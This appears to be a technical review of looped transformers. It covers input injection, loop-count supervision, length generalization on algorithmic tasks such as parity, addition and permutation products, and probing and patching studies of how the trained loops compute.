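Zhang and colleagues trained 64 small models, half with injection and half without, on running parity or adding one to a binary number. All 64 reached perfect accuracy on the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100%. Even among models with identical settings, it ranged from 10% to 95% depending on the random seed, so comparing a single run with injection to a single run without it would reveal very little about injection's effect.

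### Does a correct answer need a fixed point?

If the model runs for the right number of loops, it doesn't matter whether the state would stay correct after that. The hand-written copying program, for example, is correct only at loop n.

The same is true of some trained models. The parity and binary sum models of Fan and colleagues did not settle, yet they solved long inputs when they stopped at the right loop. Their other four models settled for a while, though they weren't trained to. All six had injection, so injection doesn't ensure that a model settles.

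Labovich sets a stricter standard by requiring that a model can run for any number of loops without getting worse. Only a correct fixed point can guarantee this. This guarantee is valuable when nobody knows the right loop count in advance. For parity, copying and addition, the loop count follows from the input length, so the state only has to remain usable for about n loops.

Labovich's measurements show that a model can settle on a wrong answer. The one-layer sudoku model with the highest accuracy on hard puzzles in the convergence test, 37.1%, settled on only two of the five puzzles that Labovich checked. Another model settled on four of the five but solved no hard puzzles. Five puzzles is a very small sample, but the second model's result is enough to show that this can happen.

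Zhang and colleagues tested the connection on more models by comparing path independence, which is whether a model ends in the same state regardless of where its loop starts, with accuracy on longer inputs. In three groups of 16 models, the rank correlations were 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21, so more path-independent models did not consistently generalize better. A much better predictor, with correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58, was whether the model finished solving every position of a training-length input within its normal number of loops.

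Injection also doesn't necessarily repair mistakes. It did in the one-number example because the single answer there depends only on x_0, so the loop can rebuild it from any state. In a long chain of steps, each result depends on the one before, and injecting the original input doesn't restore an intermediate result that the model has lost. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, models with injection showed no sustained recovery after their first error.

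### Choosing a design

Plain addition is a reasonable first choice for small algorithmic tasks. It has no parameters to tune, and Fan and colleagues used it on all six of their tasks. A learned mix is worth trying if the state grows or shrinks too quickly, because W_h can control how much of the state carries over to the next loop.

External placement is safer, since it worked with and without output normalization in Labovich's experiments. Internal placement did best on sudoku, but only with RMSNorm. If the input length determines the loop count, a model may do well without output normalization. If the loop count is unknown, output normalization is worth testing, with the placement kept the same for a fair comparison.

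The best learning rate depends on the task. With external injection, Labovich's prefix-sum models usually did best at 0.0001 or 0.0003, while the sudoku models did best at 0.001. Running several seeds at each of two or three learning rates is more informative than running many seeds at a single rate.

Different problems leave different signs:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs lead to nearly the same final state | The loop is forgetting its input | Add injection, or check whether W_e has become very small |
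| The state keeps growing from loop to loop | The loop enlarges disturbances | Lower the learning rate or normalize the output |
| Some seeds score near 100% and others near 0% | Few parameter settings are stable | Lower the learning rate, then compare external and internal placement |
| Accuracy falls soon after the training loop count, even on short inputs | The state does not settle | Add injection and output normalization, or fix the loop count |
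| The state settles on a wrong answer | The model has learned the wrong step | Change the block or the training, since more stability won't help |

A state that does not settle is harmless if the model always stops at the right loop.

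## Training on final answers, and the results

Fan and colleagues trained their looped models without any worked solutions, comparing only the output after the last loop with the correct answer.

### Predicting the whole answer at once

Language models usually learn by next-token prediction. During training, the model receives the question and the correct answer, and predicts the next token at each position. At test time, it receives only the question. It writes one token, adds that token to its input, and repeats.

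Fan and colleagues used full-output prediction instead, with # symbols in place of the answer. For copying 1011, the two formats look like this:

| Format | Input during training | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | `1011 >1011` | `**** 1011#` |
| Full-output prediction | `1011 >####` | `**** 1011#` |

The loss ignores the positions marked with stars. Both methods have the same targets, but in next-token prediction, the model can use the first two correct bits to predict the third during training. At test time, it uses its own predictions of those bits instead, so one mistake can lead to others. In full-output prediction, the answer slots contain only # symbols during both training and testing, and the model fills them all together over its n loops.

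The two output formats are almost the same for parity, because the answer is a single bit and the position that produces it has only the question as input in both formats. If a looped model does better on parity, the output format is unlikely to be the reason.

### A loop count for every example

Each training example has three parts: an input x_i, an answer y_i, and a number of loops T_i. Training minimizes

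loss = average over all examples of CE(output for x_i after T_i loops, y_i)

CE is cross-entropy, which for each answer token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The loss for an example doesn't depend on what the model would output after any other number of loops. Fan and colleagues call this step-dependent supervision.

For parity, copying and addition, T_i is the input length n. The written addition program needs n + 1 loops, so the supplied count evidently doesn't have to match a known program.

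Examples of different lengths indirectly train the intermediate steps. In copying, for example, a 3-bit string has to be in place after three loops and a 4-bit string after four. The loss doesn't check the 4-bit string after its third loop, but the same block has to finish a 3-bit string at that point. The block receives no loop number, so it can't leave all the work to a known last loop. Training on lengths 1 to 19 applies the loss after 19 different numbers of loops. Fan and colleagues expected this to favour a step that works at every length, such as moving the string one place.

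The block could also satisfy the same losses by finishing early and then holding the answer, or by using a shortcut that works only up to 19 bits. The supplied loop counts only require the answer to be ready by the last loop, and they don't constrain what the block does on longer inputs.

Variety in the loop counts therefore matters. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained looped transformers modelled on Fan and colleagues' design on nested expressions one or two levels deep, and supplied the true depth at test time. On three tasks, models with learned position codes scored 98% to 100% on expressions two levels deep, but 10%, 55% and 37% on expressions three levels deep. Training on two depths provides little of the overlap that the argument relies on. However, a more restricted design stayed exact on deeper expressions under the same protocol, so variety isn't the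 only way to get the right solution.

### Lengths, positions and settings

Training starts with the shortest inputs and gradually raises the maximum length, a schedule called a curriculum. Fan and colleagues raised the maximum every 500 steps for parity, binary sum and multiplication, every 1,000 for copying and unique set, and every 1,600 for addition. If each increase is one digit, addition reaches its full 19 digits after about 29,000 steps.

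Every model uses vectors of 256 numbers and trains for 100,000 steps on batches of 64 freshly generated examples. That makes 6.4 million examples per model, compared with about 275 billion possible pairs of 19-digit binary numbers. The learning rate stays at 0.0001 until the curriculum reaches its maximum length, then falls gradually to zero. For parity and binary sum, a running average of the parameters over many training steps worked better than the latest values. Those two models are the most sensitive to stopping at the wrong loop.

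The models have no position codes, the vectors that most transformers use to tell positions apart. A learned code for the 70th position would be useless if every training input had fewer than 70 tokens. A decoder-only model can still recover some position information without codes, because each position attends to a different number of earlier tokens. Leaving the codes out also let Fan and colleagues test looping without the effect of a special code.

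Looped Transformers for Algorithmic Tasks reports exact match on 6,400 random test samples, averaged over five training runs with different seeds. Random samples are a fairly easy test of addition because they contain few long carries. A carry passes through a random binary column only if exactly one of the two digits is 1, which happens half the time. A given carry therefore passes through the next ten columns only about once in a thousand times, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle long carries.

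### Results on six tasks

Fan and colleagues plotted their results and gave few exact numbers. Their looped models generalized better than all three next-token baselines on all six tasks. The last column lists the changes to the plain next-token baseline that they singled out as helpful.

| Task | Looped model beyond its training lengths | Helpful change to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Near perfect past 40 bits, after training on up to 20 | None mentioned |
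| Copying | Almost perfect at ten bits beyond training | A block looped 20 times |
| Addition | Almost perfect at ten digits beyond training | A block looped 20 times |
| Multiplication | Better than every baseline | A block looped 20 times |
| Binary sum | Better than every baseline | Pause tokens, slightly |
| Unique set | Better than every baseline | Pause tokens, slightly |

On copying and addition, the plain baseline had failed by ten tokens beyond the training length.

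The three next-token baselines test different explanations for the looped model's success:

- **A deeper ordinary model.** It has 20 times as many layers as the looped block, so 60 for addition. This tests whether depth alone is enough.
- **Pause tokens.** This model has the same depth but also reads 20 blank tokens before it answers. This tests whether extra room for parallel work is enough.
- **A fixed loop count.** This model runs the looped block 20 times for each token it writes, whatever the length of the input. It tests weight sharing without a loop count that grows.

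All three also differ from the main model in output format, so except on parity, comparing them with it doesn't measure how much the growing loop count contributes. A better baseline also predicts the full output with a looped block, but always runs the largest number of loops used in training. Fan and colleagues found that a variable count generally did better than this fixed one. The comparison still combines two changes, because the variable model trains at many loop counts and also runs more loops on longer test inputs.

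Fan and colleagues also tried full-output prediction without looping. On addition, the 60-layer model was worse than the looped model even at the training lengths, with or without pause tokens. They think this is because such a deep model is hard to train. The looped model runs just as many layers on the longest inputs, but it also trains on short inputs, which use far fewer.

### More seeds and longer inputs

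Kuo and colleagues trained the same architecture with 32 seeds on addition and 18 on each of three other tasks. All training inputs were shorter than 20. The table gives the average exact-match percentage over test lengths from 20 to 60 when the correct answer is not used to choose the loop.

| Loops during training | Addition | Copying | Unique set | Balanced brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8 | 33.0 | 24.4 | 51.8 |
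| n | 14.3 | 43.8 | 64.5 | 34.2 |
| Random, within 5 of n | 29.6 | 54.4 | 68.8 | 85.4 |
| Learned by the model | 39.2 | 41.3 | 77.5 | 93.2 |

The second row is the method of Fan and colleagues. It did better than a constant 20 loops on copying and unique set but worse on addition and brackets, so varying the number of loops does not always help.

These averages cover much longer inputs than the ten extra digits in the original results, so they would be lower even if the two sets of experiments agreed. The experiments roughly agree on copying, where Kuo and colleagues found average accuracy of at least 90% up to length 35 when they chose the best loop for each input with hindsight. On addition, the same measure fell below 90% after length 20, whereas Fan and colleagues reported almost perfect results ten digits past training.

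Five seeds may have been too few to show the variation, but the training schedules also differ. Kuo and colleagues lowered the learning rate from the start of training instead of waiting for a curriculum to finish. Their results varied just as much when every run started from the same weights, or when every run saw the same data in the same order, so either source of randomness was enough to produce different solutions.

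Parity models can fail on longer strings. Wu and colleagues trained three with Fan and colleagues' loop schedule, but supplied the input embeddings only at the first loop. On strings of 101 to 500 bits, the models scored 35%, 44% and 45% after n loops. The loop that gave the right answer had drifted from n by about 0.6 to 1.3 loops for every 100 extra bits. In one run, the best loop was already n − 1 at around length 60. A timing error too small to matter at length 20 can therefore make the answer wrong at length 200. Supplying the embeddings regularly might reduce the drift, but this experiment didn't test that.

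Looping does not guarantee length generalization in other designs either. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) trained models on addition with one to eight digits. At nine digits, one looped version predicted 68% of answer tokens correctly, compared with 59% for an ordinary transformer. At 32 digits, all the models averaged between 15% and 17%, even though they were given the correct earlier answer tokens.

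### Training at random loop counts

In Kuo and colleagues' random schedule, a 12-digit sum might have to be correct after any number of loops from 7 to 17. The model therefore has to finish early and keep its answer, which rules out a solution that is right only at loop 12, like the hand-written copying program.

On addition, random loop counts doubled average accuracy and made the runs more consistent, though varying the count by up to 10 loops gave lower accuracy than varying it by up to 5. On copying, random counts raised accuracy at n loops from 43.8% to 54.4% but lowered accuracy at the best loop, chosen in hindsight, from 68.7% to 55.9%. The copying models therefore became less sensitive to the stopping point.

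Kuo and colleagues explain the greater consistency in terms of gradients, which determine how each example changes the model's parameters. The changes from training after 11 loops and after 12 are partly shared and partly specific to each count. Averaging over nearby counts keeps the shared part and cancels some of the rest. To test this, they replaced random sampling with an average of the losses at every count in the range. The standard deviation between runs fell from 5.2 to 3.7 points, so consistency doesn't require random sampling. But average accuracy on addition also fell slightly, from 29.6% to 26.2%, so the shared part of the gradients isn't necessarily the part that helps on longer inputs.

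### Progressive loss and supervision at every loop

Progressive loss also trains the model on its output after different numbers of loops. McLeish and colleagues combined the loss after the full number of loops with the loss after a random smaller number. Both losses use the complete answer as the target, so the model learns to produce it in fewer loops when it can. The method comes from Bansal and colleagues' work on prefix sums.

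Training can also supply a target after every loop. If that target is always the final answer, the model learns to solve the problem in as few loops as possible. Using the next intermediate result as the target instead teaches the model to advance one step per loop, but the training data must then include those results.

Wu and colleagues compared training on final answers with training on every step, using eight-step walks through a graph. They trained five pairs of models, with the same starting weights and inputs within each pair. One model in each pair was trained only on the final node, while the other was also trained on the correct node after each of the first seven loops. When run for one extra loop, the models trained only on final answers kept their answer, and those trained on every step moved on to the next node. Moving on is useful for continuing a procedure, but it makes it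 essential to stop at the right loop.

Looped language models use both kinds of target. According to Le and colleagues, RELAY trains successive loops to predict annotated reasoning steps, while Ouro trains several loops to predict the same next token. They also describe a two-loop language model in which Bae and colleagues varied the weight of the first loop's loss and kept the final loop's weight at 1:

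| Weight on the first loop | Accuracy after loop 1 | Accuracy after loop 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.0% | 52.6% |
| 0.30 | 48.5% | 52.2% |

The extra supervision clearly improved the early answer but barely changed the final one, so it is most useful for a model that sometimes has to stop early.

### Sending gradients through fewer loops

Training normally has to store every layer's activations to calculate gradients, so twenty loops of a three-layer block need about as much memory as 60 separate layers of the same size. One way to save memory is to run all the loops but calculate gradients through only the last few. Le and colleagues give the example of Huginn, which is trained with a random loop count, a loss applied only at the end, and gradients sent back through at most eight loops.

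The earlier loops still improve, because they use the same parameters. But if the model makes a mistake in loop 3 of 20, a gradient that stops at loop 13 doesn't include loop 3's contribution to the error. Fan and colleagues suggest truncation for tasks that need many loops, and expect some loss of performance. With their training data, truncation might do limited harm, since gradients would still pass through every loop for inputs of up to eight digits.

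### Other remedies for the same tasks

Other methods besides looping can get a transformer to add longer numbers. Most of them change the model's input or output, and each one relies on some knowledge of the task.

Zhou and colleagues combined reversed answers with index hints, which are labels on the digits. In an example from McLeish and colleagues, `a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9` represents 576 + 361 = 937 with the digits reversed. The labels double the length of the answer, and the results can be unreliable. McLeish and colleagues cite work by Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, a different group from the one above, in which some runs were nearly perfect at 100 digits and others scored 0% at 90.

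Scratchpads, which Zhou and colleagues used for parity, require worked examples with well-chosen steps.

The Abacus codes of McLeish and colleagues provide the same information as index hints without extra tokens. Each digit gets a position code for its place within its own number, so all units digits share one code and all tens digits share another. During training, the codes start from a random point between 1 and 100, so 20-digit numbers can train codes for places up to about 120.

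An ordinary 16-layer model with these codes scored 92.9% on numbers beyond the training range, up to 100 digits. Input injection and looping raised this to 99.1%. The best model looped an eight-layer block twice and made half as many errors as a model with 16 separate layers and input injection. Unlike the models of Fan and colleagues, it ran the same number of loops at every length. A fixed number of loops can be enough because the model writes the reversed sum one digit at a time, with a new pass for each digit, and each pass only has to add one column and a carry.

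*Position Coupling* (2024) similarly gives related digits the same position number. It also proves that a one-layer transformer without position information can't fully solve tasks that depend on order, such as addition. The proof doesn't apply to Fan and colleagues' addition model, which runs three layers in every loop.

Another method leaves the architecture, the position codes and the reversed input format unchanged. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) first trains a model on correct sums of up to 16 digits. The model then answers 50,000 problems that are one digit longer, trains on its own answers, and repeats. Reaching 100 digits takes about 84 rounds. The model trains on longer inputs, although nobody supplies their answers, so this isn't length generalization in the strict sense.

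The results on the longest inputs come from models trained on records of every step of a procedure. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network that moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data recorded which symbol an expert program read at each step, what it wrote, and where it moved next, but not its internal state. The network learned binary addition from 20 examples. A follow-up, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), extended the results to 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication, though success varied with the training schedule. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers that are all nines takes about 50 million steps.

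| Method | Longest numbers in training | Result on longer numbers | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping n times | 19 binary digits | Almost perfect at ten digits more | The loop count |
| Abacus codes with looping | 20 decimal digits | 99.1% on average, up to 100 digits | The place of each digit, in reversed order |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | Near perfect up to 200 digits | Which digits belong together |
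| Training on its own answers | 16 digits | Near perfect up to 100 digits | Reversed digits and many rounds of training |
| Learning from full records (2025) | 3 digits | No errors found at 3,850 binary or 2,450 decimal digits | Every read, write and move |

The methods that work at the greatest lengths generally need more information about the procedure. The looped models of Fan and colleagues have to learn how to line up the digits, and they write the highest digit first, so comparing digit lengths alone understates their performance.

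The Abacus codes also worked less well in a pretrained language model. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) added similar codes to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters. Accuracy on addition fell from 91.8% to 72.9% and then 34.2% as the numbers got longer. The codes mark which digits to combine, but the model still has to learn how to carry.

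The Neural GPU, an older looped design that repeatedly applies one local rule to a grid, also generalized to much longer inputs when trained only on final answers. According to Papazov and colleagues, it trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, and its best runs could add random numbers of 2,000 digits. But only a few seeds did this, and every trained model failed on some highly regular inputs with only a few digits. Their tests therefore included numbers made of one repeated digit. Looped transformers need the same kind of test, because a model could add random numbers accurately and still fail on long carries.

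### Knowing the loop count in advance

The main objection to Fan and colleagues' method is that it requires knowing T(n). *Position as Probability* (2025) describes the looped model as perfect only at the predetermined number of loops, with accuracy falling to zero when it runs for more or fewer. This description is more accurate for parity and binary sum than for the other four tasks, where the models' outputs stayed stable for a while.

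Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the loop count, which ordinary training does not, but reply that this is less demanding than collecting worked solutions. They also point out that the trained model's confidence can determine when to stop looping at test time, though training still requires the supplied counts.

How much information the count provides depends on the task. In copying, n is exactly the distance each symbol has to move. For addition, the precise count seems less important, since Kuo and colleagues got better average results with counts deliberately wrong by up to five. Requiring the count is a more serious problem for a puzzle such as sudoku, where the size of the input doesn't determine how many steps the solution takes.

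Kuo and colleagues also trained a model without T(n). It learned which loop counts to use from its training loss, with only a maximum of 20 set in advance. It scored 39.2% on longer additions, compared with 14.3% for models trained at exactly n loops. On copying, where the right count is most informative, it scored 41.3%, below both the models trained with n loops (43.8%) and those trained at random counts around n (54.4%).

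## What the trained loop actually computes

A model trained only on final answers might compute one column of a sum per loop, or it might finish much earlier and carry the answer unchanged through the remaining loops. Researchers have to examine the hidden state between loops to tell which happens, and the most obvious methods can be uninformative.

### Why comparing loops can mislead

One test is to skip a loop and see whether the answer changes. Another is to compare what the block does in successive loops. Suppose a parity model runs for 20 loops but has the answer after eight and then stays at a fixed point. Skipping loop 15 changes nothing, because that loop would have returned the state it received. Loops 15 and 16 look identical, because the block is processing the same state in both. The results of both tests would be the same whether the first eight loops handled one bit each or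 the first loop computed the whole answer.

Zhang and colleagues proved this for any model that reaches a fixed point, then ran the tests on their 64 models for running parity and adding one. In the 50 models that solved enough examples to test, skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong. Accuracy on longer inputs varied widely and had little relation to the similarity between loops.

Larger models may have the same problem, since *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that looped language models often reach a fixed point if they keep looping. Other models cycle through several states. The parity model in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) had a cycle of four, so its hidden state closely resembled the one from four loops earlier. Skipping four loops of such a model might look harmless even though skipping one would not.

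### Measuring when each answer settles

Zhang and colleagues instead measured when each answer settles. They applied the model's output layer after every loop and recorded the convergence time τ(n, i), the first loop from which the output at position i keeps its final value. Writing ŷ_i^t for the output at position i after loop t:

τ(n, i) = the smallest k such that ŷ_i^t = ŷ_i^T for every t from k to T

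The longest convergence time at any position, τ_max(n), shows how the work grows with input length. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Growth of τ_max | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | Likely procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | A shortcut with a fixed number of steps |
| Logarithmic | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Combining symbols in pairs |
| Linear | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Moving along the input at a constant speed |

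To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues trained a parity model that had access to bit i only from loop i onward, which forced it to work through the string in order. Its convergence time grew by exactly one loop per bit. For models with a fixed number of loops, convergence time should have stayed flat, but it grew by about 0.4 loops per bit over the few lengths they could solve. Zhang and colleagues describe no control known to use the logarithmic method. The measure is therefore better for identifying a linear procedure than for distinguishing a logarithmic procedure from one with a fixed number of loops.

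It also applies only to inputs the model solves, and it detects when an answer becomes readable and stable, which may be after the model computed it.

### A frontier that moves only as fast as it must

The main experiments used running products of permutations. The model reads a list of permutations and, at each position, outputs the combined effect of all the permutations so far, so every position has a known right answer. Training used lists of up to 32 permutations.

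Every model that learned this task on S4 or A5 had a computation frontier. Positions behind the frontier were solved, positions ahead of it were still pending, and the frontier advanced by a nearly constant number of positions per loop. This number is the frontier speed, v. Nothing in the training data specified it, but it closely followed the number of loops available. These are the results for S4:

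| Loops in training (T) | Speed required (n/T) | Speed measured (v) | Share of a 64-item list solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 | 55% |
| n | 1 | 1.00 | 98% |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 | 19% |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues call this the budget law. Across 23 models and an eightfold range of required speeds, v was proportional to (n/T)^0.98. The last column shows that a fast frontier didn't always stay intact on longer lists. The models in that test ran for 2.5 times their usual number of loops, so some of the losses may come from overthinking.

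Part of the law follows from arithmetic, because a frontier slower than n/T would leave the last positions unsolved, and the training loss penalizes that. Training on many lengths extends this requirement to earlier positions, since with T = n a list of five has to be finished by loop 5. Surprisingly, training doesn't push the speed above this minimum. The same kind of model can run at a speed of 4 on S4, yet models with more loops available learned slower procedures. A slower frontier may be easier to learn because each pass through the block does less work, but Zhang and colleagues haven't shown that models with more loops could learn faster solutions just as easily.

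The law holds only within limits set by the task. On A5, required speeds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 produced measured speeds of 0.48, 1.00, 1.90 and about 2.5, so the models fell well short of the highest required speed. On parity, v never dropped below about 1 to 1.5, however many loops the model had. Combining two bits is hardly more work than combining one, so going slower would not make each step simpler. A parity model with more loops than it needs therefore finishes early and does no useful work in the remaining loops.

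The frontier also explains why extra loops can improve accuracy even when the input length is unchanged. Some S4 models were trained with ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 3 loops, which is eight loops for 32 permutations. Under this schedule, the speed the frontier needed to reach the end in time varied with length, and the small models settled at about two positions per loop. At that speed, the frontier should reach the end of a list of 32 after 16 loops. On lists of that length, the small models had 69% of positions right after eight loops and 97% after 16, but accuracy had fallen to 78% after 48.

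The trained models didn't learn the faster method of combining permutations in pairs, even with learned position codes.

### The same pattern on other tasks

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the RASP-L group) reports a frontier on a different task. Each prompt described a small machine with four to eight states and gave a list of symbols that move it between states. In models trained with one loop per symbol, the answer at position k first became correct at loop k.

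Sesodia and colleagues tracked their models' progress around the 16-node ring with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular node from the hidden state. On an eight-link walk, a two-layer block with 16 loops advanced about one link per loop in two of three runs. This was roughly the speed it needed, because it had trained on walks of up to 15 links. The eight-layer block had only four loops, so it needed to move faster, and it followed several links per loop.

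The ordinary 32-layer transformer that solved the task showed no such progression. On a four-link walk, the probes found no node beyond the starting point in its first 25 layers, then found all four between layers 26 and 30.

How far a loop advances can also vary within a single model, depending on the hidden state the block receives. Wu and colleagues froze the weights of a trained graph model and added a linear layer that adjusted the hidden state before one extra loop. One version of this layer made the block advance one link, with 99.6% accuracy, and another made it advance two, with 98.2%. The adjustment works partly by changing the model's attention patterns. Copying only these patterns from an adjusted run into an unadjusted one raised accuracy on the one-link step from 39.2% to 61.6%.

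### Changing the state partway through

Even if the answer can be read from the hidden state, later loops may not use it. Activation patching tests this by replacing part of the hidden state during a run and letting the model continue.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one loop and recorded which answers changed. Errors introduced earlier in the list spread to pending positions but did not affect positions behind the frontier. The boundary between the two groups moved at each model's measured v. No replacement affected positions to its left, but this would be true of any model where positions can't read later ones.

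The models differed in whether they repaired the damaged position itself. One A5 model restored almost every answer behind its frontier, but two S4 models and an S5 model almost never did. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a whole solved section from another input, an S4 model kept at least 97% of the inserted answers, whereas the A5 model returned to the correct answers for its own input in 99% of cases.

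Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter test. They took two inputs that described the same machine and differed only in their first eight symbols, which left the machine in different states. At loop 8, they copied the vector of 128 numbers at position 8 from the first run into the second. If later positions use that vector, the second run should then follow the path the machine takes on the first input. The two paths gave different answers in 237 pairs. In all ten models, the second run in every one of these pairs followed the first input's path exactly through positions 9 to 32, when each answer was read at the loop when the frontier reached that position.

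This is strong evidence that the frontier carries the computation, but it doesn't show that the vector holds only the machine's state, because copying the vector copies everything in it.

### Why S5 failed and A5 did not

The models learned running products in A5 but not in S5 under the usual curriculum. The two tasks are in the same complexity class, so that can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues traced it to learning the basic operation, combining two permutations. The table shows how long it took blocks of width 128 to learn this operation.

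| Task | Elements | Pairs to learn | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 24 | 576 | About 500 |
| Addition modulo 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 2,500 |
| A5 | 60 | 3,600 | About 4,000 |
| S5 | 120 | 14,400 | Not learned in 40,000 |

At width 256, the block could learn the S5 pairs, but it failed to learn pairs and long chains together. Zhang and colleagues solved this by changing the curriculum to train on pairs alone for the first 20,000 steps, then raise the maximum length to 4, 8, 16 and 32. All ten runs learned the task, with a reported exact match of at least 92% on lists twice as long as those in training.

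Another measurement in the paper is a reason for some caution about that figure. On lists of 64, the S5 models got 26%, 38% and 51% of positions right after 16, 24 and 32 loops, which almost exactly matches a speed of one position per loop. After 48 loops they got 64% right, below the 75% expected at that speed. The frontier may have been breaking up in some runs.

Complexity theory didn't predict the failure on S5, since these models had n loops, far more than the task needs in principle. Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (*Rotate the Loop*, 2026) also trained looped transformers on both groups, using vectors of 512 numbers. After 32 loops on lists of 128, their best design gave the right final product 89% of the time for A5 and 81% for S5. Those scores are conditional on the earlier products being right, so they are not comparable with exact match, but they confirm that looped models can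 learn S5 and that it is harder than A5.

### Finding the procedure and moving it

Even for A5, success depended heavily on luck. Of the 22 runs from scratch, 14 failed and never got past the second position. The successful runs had no advantage in architecture or training method.

Models that had learned the task adapted easily to a different loop schedule when Zhang and colleagues trained them further from their existing weights, a method called a warm start. All four A5 models that moved from n loops to the much shorter logarithmic schedule learned the task again, and their frontier speed rose from 1.0 to 2.0. On S4, the same change raised frontier speed from 1.0 to 2.4, and the reverse change lowered it from 2.4 to 1.2, in four of four runs each. However, the adapted A5 models worked only within a narrow range of loop counts. On lists of 32, they got 76% of positions right after 12 to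 16 loops but only 13% after 48.

When Zhang and colleagues forced the models to work in order by revealing one permutation per loop, the models failed on every permutation task, including A5, although the same method worked on parity. Adding a loss after every loop didn't help on A5 or S5.

Zhang and colleagues also trained four models with n loops on the 32-bit prefix-sum benchmark. Two solved at least 96% of 128-bit strings but no 256-bit strings, and the other two failed at 64 bits. They suggest that attention is more fragile at long range than the convolutions used by Bansal and colleagues, which reach 512 bits. That can't be the whole explanation, because Labovich's looped transformers solved over 99% of 512-bit strings with some combinations of injection and normalization.

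### Two ways to follow a chain of relations

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan examined models that follow relations through a graph of facts. A prompt might name a person and then list "manager", "neighbour" and "doctor", and the answer is the doctor of the neighbour of that person's manager. They trained the models only on final answers, using prompts with up to 11 relations. Models based on Fan and colleagues' design learned a different procedure from those based on Kohli and colleagues' design.

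The model based on Fan and colleagues' design stores the current person at a fixed position, the marker where it will give the answer. In each loop, attention from the marker moves to the next relation, and the block applies that relation to the stored person. We can call this the "register model" because the marker works like a register in a computer processor. On chains of 14 relations, three more than in training, the output layer could read the right intermediate person from the marker at every step.

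The model based on Kohli and colleagues' design, the "relay model", passes an intermediate result along the sequence from one relation to the next. The manager becomes readable at the position of the first relation, the neighbour at the position of the second, and so on. The furthest position with a readable result advances by roughly one to two positions per loop.

The two procedures resemble the two hand-written parity programs. One program keeps the running result in the answer slot, and the other passes it along the string.

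Patching supports both descriptions. In the register model, Liang, Jin and Pan replaced the state at the marker with the state from another prompt. The model then applied the next relation in the original prompt to the other prompt's person, with 95.2% accuracy at the 14th relation. In the relay model, they continuously replaced the state at position 5 with one from a chain that started with a different person. The final answer changed to match that chain in 73.4% of cases.

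Input injection is only one of several differences between the two designs:

| | Register model | Relay model |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Added in every loop | Supplied once |
| Loops in training | One per input token | Random, from 2 to 8 |
| Curriculum | Longer inputs on a fixed schedule | Longer inputs after reaching an accuracy threshold |
| Final normalization | Inside every loop | Only before the output |
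| Answer position | A marker after the relations | The last padding position |
| Attention to padding | Allowed | Blocked |
| Output matrix | Separate from the embeddings | Shared with the embeddings |

The models of Zhou and colleagues also add the input in every loop and train with one loop per symbol, but they have a moving frontier. Those two features are therefore not enough to produce a register. The position of the answer may matter, since Zhou and colleagues read each answer at the symbol's own position instead of at a shared marker.

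### Readable but no longer usable

Both chain-following models can contain the right information in a form that the next loop can't use. In the relay model, Liang, Jin and Pan placed the vector for an intermediate person at the frontier for one loop. They took the vector either when it first became readable or five loops later. The output layer could still identify the person from the older vector 96.9% of the time, but the average probability of the correct next person peaked at 0.038 with that vector, compared with 0.650 with the fresh one.

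They then averaged the difference between fresh and old vectors over many examples. Adding this average to an old vector raised the probability to 0.698, while subtracting it from a fresh vector lowered the probability to 0.031. The adjustment also worked at positions beyond the training range, although its effect weakened with distance. The vector seems to encode both the person's identity and whether the value is ready for the next step.

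In the register model, the relations carry a similar signal. A relation's vector changes after the model uses it, which stops the model from using it again. When Liang, Jin and Pan gave the sixth relation the vector it would normally have two loops after use, the model skipped to the seventh, and accuracy on that step fell from 100% to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between the vectors of unused and used relations restored accuracy to 100%. A random vector of the same size had no effect in a similar test at the 14th relation. The model has no position codes or loop number, and it appears to keep its place by marking the relations it has used, much as a hand-written program can use flags.

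Zhou and colleagues found that freezing a position's state too early can also reduce accuracy. They froze each position as soon as its answer appeared, while the remaining positions continued to update. In models that kept 99.8% of their answers through loop 64 without freezing, final accuracy fell to 4.1%. Freezing each position two loops later restored it to 99.8%, though another group of models needed a delay of four loops. Storing the early answers outside the model caused no errors, so the answers were already correct when they appeared.

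These results don't contradict the finding about old vectors, because Liang, Jin and Pan inserted a vector at the frontier for one loop, while Zhou and colleagues held vectors constant for the rest of the run. A new vector can be enough to continue the computation if it keeps updating, and later positions may depend on those updates.

Training also affects how long an answer stays readable. When Zhou and colleagues always applied the loss to the last position, accuracy fell from 100% at loop 32 to 22.3% at loop 64. Applying it to one random position per example kept accuracy at 99.8%. Only the random-position loss required an early position to keep its answer until the end of a longer input.

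### Why long chains break down

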